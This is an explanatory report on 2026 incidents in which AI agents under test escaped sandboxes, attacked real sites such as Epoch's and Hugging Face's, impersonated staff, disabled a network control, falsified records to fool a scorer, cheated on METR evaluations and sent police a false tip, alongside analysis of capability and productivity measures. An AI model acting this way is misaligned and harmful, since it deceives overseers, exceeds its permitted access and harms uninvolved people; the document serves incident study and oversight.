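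On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and for the private logs of FrontierMath evaluations. Epoch noticed the activity and opened a "hotline" through which the agents could write to its staff. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which draws on the two organisations' published accounts, gives the totals for three hours:

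- 36,411 requests to a test endpoint, a web address that Epoch had prepared for programs to contact
- 487 messages through the hotline, some from agents posing as real Epoch employees, or as engineers or auditors who needed the results
- more than 200 attempts to reach the evaluation logs
- an attempt to break into the site's database.

The requests averaged more than three a second, or about 900 per agent. They show how persistent the agents were but are a poor measure of harm, because the endpoint was there to attract them. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that no private data was accessed.

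Trajectory Labs learned what had happened from the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. By then Epoch had been dealing with the agents on its site without having agreed to take part. The two organisations decided to continue on a local copy of the website. On 23 October, Trajectory Labs found that some agents had recognised the copy and gone back to the real site. It blocked the route they had used, but one agent found another route. After Trajectory Labs blocked all direct connections, an agent obtained the site's public pages through an outside service.

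The agents also cooperated by using a shared store of software packages as a message board, where they exchanged information about weaknesses and ways around the restrictions. In one run, on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, one agent posted a method that another used to obtain passwords and complete its task.

Epoch agreed to further tests from 26 October, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents sent more than 65,000 requests to the endpoint and again posed as staff. These numbers don't show that the agents had become more aggressive, because the tests may have run for longer and the site's owner had consented this time.

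Trajectory Labs then moved the agents to environments with no internet connection and added a fake control that appeared to block the network. The agents disabled it in all three completed runs. Because the control was fake, they did not escape, but they evidently treated a restriction as an obstacle to remove. With only three runs, the result is consistent with any true rate above about 37%. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

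Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, but Epoch could not independently confirm this, so the experiment is weaker evidence about Google's model than the headlines implied. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* counts 80 agents, while the other reports give about 40 for the first incident. The higher figure may include agents that took no part in that incident.

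This shows how trained agents behave when they can't succeed honestly. It was not strictly reward hacking, because the agents were no longer being trained and so had no reward to earn.

### Bad instructions or a hostile goal?

The obvious objection is that Trajectory Labs' own setup encouraged this behavior. It gave the agents an impossible task, told them never to give up and left them connected to the internet. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs has admitted mistakes, including not getting Epoch's consent beforehand and not adding more safeguards. It now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

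Poor task design contributed to other incidents too. Redwood Research investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the testing company had invented a name for a target and later discovered that it matched a real web domain. UK AISI has asked readers to interpret an incident in one of its own evaluations "with caution and nuance", partly because of its design choices.

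The objection explains the persistence well but the impersonation less well, because an order not to give up isn't permission to deceive strangers, and most human contractors would understand that. The behaviour could still do harm, because the owner of a small firm may also ask for something impossible, such as a quotation from a supplier that has closed, and add "don't come back until you have it".

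However, nothing in the published accounts requires a hostile goal. Anthropic uses the term agentic misalignment for cases in which a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions, and these agents were pursuing the task they had been given. The same seems true of the Hugging Face attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that investigators think the agents chose the company because it might hold information that would help them complete the evaluation. An agent with a hostile goal might also stick to its task while someone was watching, so the best way to tell the explanations apart is to change the conditions:

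| Change | Over-literal obedience | A trained habit of finishing | A goal of the agent's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the order to continue | Stops and reports the problem | Often carries on | Carries on if this serves its goal |
| Forbid contact with outside systems | Obeys | Sometimes breaks the rule | Breaks it when it expects nobody to notice |
| Correct the agent halfway through | Stops | Stops late or not at all | May only appear to stop |
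| Give it a new, unrelated task | Works on the new task | Shows the same persistence there | Returns to its old aim |

The first change would be the most informative for the Trajectory Labs experiment. If agents were given the same impossible task but not told to continue, and they reported that the problems didn't exist, the instructions would be mostly to blame. The agents' evasion of the blocks is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent may think a blocked connection is a technical fault. An explicit ban would be a better test, and METR's 2025 finding suggests that some models would break it.

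Evidence on whether models respond to correction is mixed. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that in another test, Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people did not help. This persistence doesn't look like over-literal obedience, but a strong habit would explain it as well as a goal would. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to act this way. Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test in May, but Google says in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI testing* that the model stopped in all three cases.

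The DeepMind study offers some evidence against a fixed goal of cheating. All its agents had the same weights, so they all shared any lasting goal in those weights. Yet among the agents that noticed the shortcut, more refused it than used it. Much of the difference must have come from what each agent had read and seen by then.

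## What users gain, and how it is measured

When agents cheat, test results also become a poor guide to how useful they are. Discussions of their usefulness often mix up four measures:

- A *benchmark score* is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that an agent gets right.
- *Task length* is how long a job the agent can complete at a stated success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need.
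- *Output per worker* is how much somebody using the agent produces, such as the number of quotations the owner of the small firm compares in a week.
- *Value to the customer* is what the output is worth to whoever it is for, after costs. For the owner, this might be the saving on boxes, minus the price of the agent and the time spent checking its work.

An agent can improve results on one measure without improving them on another. For example, a business owner may compare twice as many price quotes with an agent's help but still pay the same for boxes.

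### Time horizons

The best-known measure of task length is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
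2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

In simplified form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted METR's original figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%. These give a k of about 0.81. The same curve reaches 90% at about 9 minutes and 99% at about half a minute, though the last figure is a long extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

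A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Somebody who delegates the same kind of job every week may therefore see a success rate much higher or lower than 50%.

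The 50% horizon has grown very quickly:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Over 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

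GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in the original report because METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January. A change of this size for the same model suggests that small differences between models mean little.

The horizon grew twelvefold in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, doubling about every 3.3 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, possibly shorter since 2024. The recent rate is very uncertain, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The lower end would mean a doubling about every five months, and the upper end about every two months.

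The interval is so wide because METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. According to METR's January update, only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. Its horizon at 80% reliability was about 4 hours.

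### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) reported three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Using its usual harness, METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model. In one task, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
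|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. With little data left to fix the upper end of the curve, the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

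METR considers none of the three numbers robust. The 11.3-hour figure is probably the most useful to a customer, who gains nothing from a program that passes a test by reading the answers. It may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks on which it cheated. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

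METR has since used other kinds of tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five hard tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and an exercise in conceptual reasoning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

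This pattern fits how developers train agents. A program can check the results of much coding and mathematics, but a good choice of research question is harder to reward because its value may not be clear for years.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists unrealistic features of the tasks, most of which METR had acknowledged. A program scores every result, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks punish a mistake severely. These are reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of office work, and METR itself has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the horizon shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, since a model that couldn't do tidy tasks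 would hardly do better with untidy ones.

OpenAI's records of its own research work allow a comparison with jobs that people actually wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed such jobs on their own:

| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve like METR's, drawn through the midpoint of each October range, crosses 50% success at a task length of about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI after allowing for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. The match is partly luck, because a curve through two points is a crude estimate and Naam used a different method. He calculates that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times too long for work at OpenAI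 and 41 times too long at Google.

Part of this difference comes from how METR times people. Its professionals are new to each project, as a freelancer would be, and Naam cites estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for this still leaves a factor of three or four. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections. This is less certain, since if researchers give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

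Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%).

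Other tests of professional work also give lower results than the time horizons might suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, even though two led its general index of AI capability. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models on high-value work in fields such as law, finance and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. They chose very hard tasks, so the score is weak evidence of how well models do ordinary office work.

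### Small errors over many steps

An agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail most long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p and one error ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent with 99% success per step completes 37% of 100-step tasks, and one with 99.9% completes 90%. A tenfold cut in the error rate therefore makes the agent far more useful for long tasks, although a user who watched only a few steps would hardly notice the improvement.

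In practice, agents can notice errors and correct them. Suppose each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time at first:

| What the agent does about errors | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| Repairs none | 37% |
| Repairs half | 61% |
| Repairs 90% | 90% |
| Repairs 90%, but also spoils 0.5% of its correct steps | 55% |

Correct steps are 99 times as common as errors, so even a small tendency to "fix" correct steps undoes much of the benefit of checking, as the last row shows.

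A person can also check the work. Suppose an agent that can't correct itself attempts all 100 steps, and the owner catches every failure and has it start again. The agent will need an average of 2.7 attempts, or about 273 steps. If the owner instead checks after every ten steps and sends back only the faulty stage, the agent needs about 111 steps, but the owner has to do about 11 reviews. This saves the agent's time but uses more of the owner's attention, which the owner hoped to save by delegating.

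These calculations assume that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. But GPT-5 failed every time at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retrying those wouldn't help. If the chance of an error were the same for every minute of every task, its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 32% of its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes. It was 25 minutes, so some fairly short tasks must have been hard for reasons other than their length. Retrying also can't undo some errors, such as a mistaken order that has already reached the supplier.

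### Output per worker

The evidence on workers' output is mixed, partly because the tools have changed quickly. METR's 2025 trial had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The sample was small, but the random assignment makes the result much stronger evidence than the developers' own impressions.

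The tools in that trial ran on models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The remaining tasks were probably those where AI helped least. METR thought developers had probably become faster with AI, but it didn't consider its estimates reliable.

Companies can count activity more easily than value, but the counts can be misleading. A developer who splits one large pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) into two small ones doubles the number of requests without producing anything more, and somebody still has to review each one. Even changes that improve the program don't help customers until they use a version that includes them. OpenAI has reported an increase in measurable research activity, but TechRadar notes that this doesn't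 by itself show that science is progressing faster.

One of the best field studies outside programming is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which compared the output of 5,172 customer support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which the workers could ignore. With it, they resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers worked faster and better, while the best workers got slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. An assistant that suggests replies is much simpler than an agent, so the 15% can't be applied to today's systems. But the pattern is similar to METR's trial, where people who already knew their work very well gained nothing.

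### Twelve times as productive?

The largest claimed gains come from AI companies. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and published its findings in November. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Over the previous year, however, Anthropic's models had improved only 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's index of benchmark scores (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

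The two figures could both be right. If half the work of improving a model consists of things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run, a twelvefold gain in the other half increases overall speed by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85.

The two figures also have different baselines. The employees compared working with AI to working without it, while the 1.9 measures recent progress against an earlier period when they already used it. But the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR's own trial had shown that developers can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster.

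METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. He also complains that Anthropic required METR to redact the most compelling evidence. Until more of that evidence is public, outsiders can't determine how much of the 1.9 is due to AI.

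### Review, mistakes and spending

Suppose the supplier job takes the owner an hour. An agent does it correctly 80% of the time, the owner needs 10 minutes to check the result, and when it is wrong the owner does the whole job again. The average cost is

10 + 0.20 × 60 = 22 minutes,

a saving of 38 minutes. This assumes that the owner catches every mistake. If 5 bad results in 100 get through and each costs 10 hours to put right, the average becomes

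10 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 600 = 49 minutes.

If 7 in 100 get through, the saving is gone, so the cost of undetected mistakes can matter more than the agent's success rate. Mistakes are easy to miss in a busy office, and OpenAI's researchers report that work that looks finished may still need substantial correction.

The agents can also be expensive. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at customer prices, 62% more than in September. The 90th percentile was $23,000 a day. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers suggest that researchers value the agents highly, though nobody had to give anything up.

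METR has tried to compare the cost of agents and people directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. METR measured this with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, although METR considers this very uncertain.

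Six AI models then worked on the same problem, each with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 improved on the starting program by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, which would have cost roughly $2,500 and $3,750 at the human rate. People had already optimised that program many times, which made further progress difficult, and newer models may do better.

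The $2,400 that OpenAI's median researcher used in a day would pay for 16 hours of human work at METR's rate of $150 an hour. OpenAI's researchers probably cost more than that, and the company presumably runs its own models for less than it charges customers, but a small firm would have to pay the full price.

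## What connected agents did without permission in 2026

In 2026, some agents caused trouble for people who had never used one. They broke into companies' systems, published malicious software and sent the police an invented tip. Nearly all the well-documented cases happened while a developer or a government institute was testing or training a model, and in most of them the agent was trying to finish its assigned task.

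### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case began with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to reveal a secret string called the flag. An automated scorer then checked the result. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, though the agents could fetch software packages from a store inside the company's network. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another. To measure everything the models could do, it left out the filters that stop its public products from helping with hacking.

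From 8 July, the agents used the package store to message each other, and found a way through it to the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

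The agents started with passwords and keys that Hugging Face's users had exposed online, then exploited weaknesses in the company's own systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They went from the first of these workers to controlling parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached the live product.

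OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported:

- 8 May: An agent in training couldn't open the files that its spreadsheet task required, and tried to break into the package store.
- 12–13 May: Another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Others found the note and added their own.
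- 26 May: Agents reached the internet through the store. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity.
- 27 June: A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop.
- 4–5 July: The agents' activity made the store crash. Staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about.
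- 7 July: The tests resumed, and agents found new routes the next day.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems.
- 19–20 July: Another alert, this time about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI recognised the connection and stopped the tests.

OpenAI therefore stopped the tests nine days after its agents first ran code at Hugging Face. By then the attack was largely over. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had ended their runs by 12 July, and the attack had produced little that helped with the test. Hugging Face had also discovered the intrusion on its own and replaced some of the stolen credentials.

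As well as using the package store, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a German wiki and ten other websites, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. They posted in places open to the public, which is closer to spam than to hacking.

### Why they chose Hugging Face

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found a more specific motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they mistakenly believed that the scorer would read the record of each attempt and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The agents apparently broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked.

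Learning to deceive a scorer is more serious than stealing answers because it can let an agent cheat on many tests instead of one. At least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified results. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small trials. Whenever the agents wrote down a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people, but people investigating an incident rely on the same records.

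The agents also wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their scope, yet over 90% of those active on the message board at the time soon joined the attack. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. A habit of finishing their own tasks doesn't explain this. A likely explanation is that OpenAI had rewarded models during training for collaborating through an approved tool, and the agents may have carried this over to the message board.

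Conclusions about the agents' motives call for caution. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run new tests on the research model. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They noticed no lies in its analysis but found errors, and they say it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

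### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases and found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In each, Claude had to find a flag on a fictional company's network and was told that the network was a simulation without internet access. But the connection was open because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. As in OpenAI's test, the safeguards against hacking were off.

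In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company in the exercise and instead attacked a real one with the same name. It took passwords and keys and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but continued. In two runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and at one point it tried to get money for a phone number so that it could register the address. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be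 "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that the internet was a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026, which was probably later than anything in its training data.

The third model, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the system was real. Anthropic says its newest model behaved best, but that three accidental cases are not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence that their targets were real.

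The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, identified all three the next day and notified the companies on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

SecurityWeek reports a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January. Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. It then ran a larger search and selected 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The Next Web sees the four incidents as one problem in the supply of tests rather than four separate model failures, because the same partner built all the tests involved.

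That explains how the models got online, but not fully what they did there. In July, Anthropic also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a deeper investigation, it identified two recurring alignment problems. Claude tended to dismiss or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was sometimes reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Neither problem requires the model to have a goal of its own, and Anthropic had seen no evidence of such a goal in the July cases.

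### Tests with deliberate internet access

On 4 August, UK AISI reported an incident that misconfiguration can't explain, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. The agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions, again with its cybersecurity safeguards off.

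OpenAI describes two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, tried to get round limits on accounts and requests, and registered with outside network services. Nobody had told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the open internet, which UK AISI considers a possible cause. Without such rules, registering for an outside service might look permitted, but using the token is harder to explain because it belonged to someone else.

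### The training run of 20 September

According to the Israeli news site ynet, OpenAI's next disclosed incident began when an agent in a training run had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a post. Its search tool didn't provide the answer, and the network blocked other search engines. The agent then found a gap in the network's filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France to check that the connection worked.

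This time, the monitoring worked quickly. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert appeared about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. But the training run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether they needed to stop it. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. (Some syndicated reports misprint the date as 2 September.)

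The agent was online for about 2 hours and 42 minutes, and for about nine-tenths of that time someone at OpenAI had already seen the alert. A working automatic stop, or a clear rule about who had to act, would have prevented most of that time online, while faster detection would have saved only minutes. The known consequences were small because the agent only asked a chatbot questions, but a more harmful action might have taken much less than two and a half hours.

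### Forms, a university server and a murder tip

Anthropic later extended its search beyond cybersecurity tests and on 9 October published a report on ordinary web tasks. In one case, a scientific analysis tool on a university's website returned an error while Claude Mythos Preview was using it. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the model found a flaw in the site and used it to run commands on the university's server. ynet adds that the model carried out the calculation this way. In other cases, models accessed public information without paying the fee or bypassed limits on their web tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step.

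Haiku 4.5 also sent the false tip to the police. Anthropic had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, in which the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. This case was therefore partly a failure of instructions, although most people wouldn't need a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case.

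The website's system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the investigators. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the model submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it nine days after that, on 7 October. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Quicker notification would have shortened the delay a little, but for most of that time nobody was checking what the model had sent.

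Anthropic says the cases in its October report had minimal effects and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It attributes part of the behaviour to training environments that rewarded models for getting round the limits of their tools, and it is removing or repairing those environments. According to ynet's account of the report, in most of the cases a model met an obstacle and looked for a way round it instead of stopping.

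### The cases compared

| Case | Task | Access intended | What the agents reached | Harm | Noticed and stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Attack a program through a set weakness | Software packages only | The internet, one another and Hugging Face's systems | Control of servers; copies of private code and data | Tests stopped after 9 days, when the attack had faded |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Find a flag in a simulation | No internet | A real company's database | Stolen credentials; access to live data | Found on 24 July, after the runs had ended |
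| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Find a flag in a simulation | No internet | A public software registry and a security company | Malicious code on 15 systems; stolen credentials | Registry removed the package after an hour; Anthropic found the run on 24 July |
| Anthropic, research model | Find a flag in a simulation | No internet | A company's application | Unauthorised access | The model stopped itself; found on 24 July |
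| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Cybersecurity test | No internet | A third party's system | Unauthorised access | Found about 7 months later |
| UK AISI | Enter a simulated network | Internet, without rules for its use | Outside services and another agent's token | Unauthorised use of a token and services | Reported on 4 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Identify a person | A search tool | An outside chatbot | None reported | Alert after 12 minutes; stopped 2.5 hours later |
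| Anthropic, university | Scientific analysis | A public web tool | Commands on the university's server | Minimal, according to Anthropic | Reported on 9 October |
| Anthropic, police tip | Invent and do tasks on random pages | Web pages, with no rule against forms | A police tip form | A false tip, which went to spam | Found after 72 days |

The September run is the clearest case of staff interrupting an agent while it was still using its outside connection. Most of the others ended without the developer intervening, because the run finished, the agent stopped itself or somebody else's security system removed what it had published. Outsiders did much of the containment. PyPI took down the package and Philadelphia's spam filter caught the tip, though neither PyPI nor Philadelphia had agreed to take part in an AI company's test.

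### What each addition contributed

All the outside harm in the table required an internet connection. For the false tip, the agent needed little else, since it only had to fill in a form. Whether a developer had meant to provide the connection mattered less to how severe the cases were. OpenAI's agents had to break out to get access, yet they did more damage than UK AISI's agents, which had been given it deliberately.

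Control of a computer made the more serious cases possible. The agents at Hugging Face wrote and ran their own programs, and Mythos 5 built the package it published. An agent that could only read pages and submit forms might still have misled the police, but it could hardly have taken over a cluster of servers.

The contribution of trained persistence is harder to isolate, but OpenAI found several kinds of evidence for it. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and many of these are probably impossible. They make up 22% of the test but accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about

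(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents also joined the message board more often when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. This could mean that persistence leads to rule-breaking, or simply that an agent with more time has more chances to come across the board. As in the Trajectory Labs experiment, the agents in trouble were mostly those with no honest way to succeed.

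Training records strengthen the case. In one exercise, an agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the program offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned the reward. In another exercise, it earned a reward by copying the program it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the surroundings both increased during the training that led to the research model. The policy gradient would produce this increase if such attempts kept succeeding, but the model was also becoming more capable, so the increase doesn't prove that rewards caused the behaviour.

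Trained persistence probably didn't cause every incident. In Anthropic's flag tests, Claude was told to break into something and had reason to think that everything it could reach was fictional. Correcting that false belief was enough to end the research model's attack. Opus 4.7 carried on after its belief had changed, so a tendency to finish the task seems a better explanation in its case.

### Mistakes and switched-off safeguards

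Developers made the break-ins easier through both deliberate choices and mistakes. They deliberately removed the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work so they could measure the most a model can do, which is reasonable if the sandbox holds. Their mistakes included the open connection in Anthropic's tests, the impossible tasks and the shared package store that agents could use to get out.

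Removing the safeguards probably made a large difference. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. The rate with the instructions and harness of OpenAI's public products was less than a hundredth of the rate with the plainer research setup. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the attempts that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary and favour OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI designed the measurement after it knew what had gone wrong. Anthropic also says that its public safeguards would have blocked what Claude did in the July cases.

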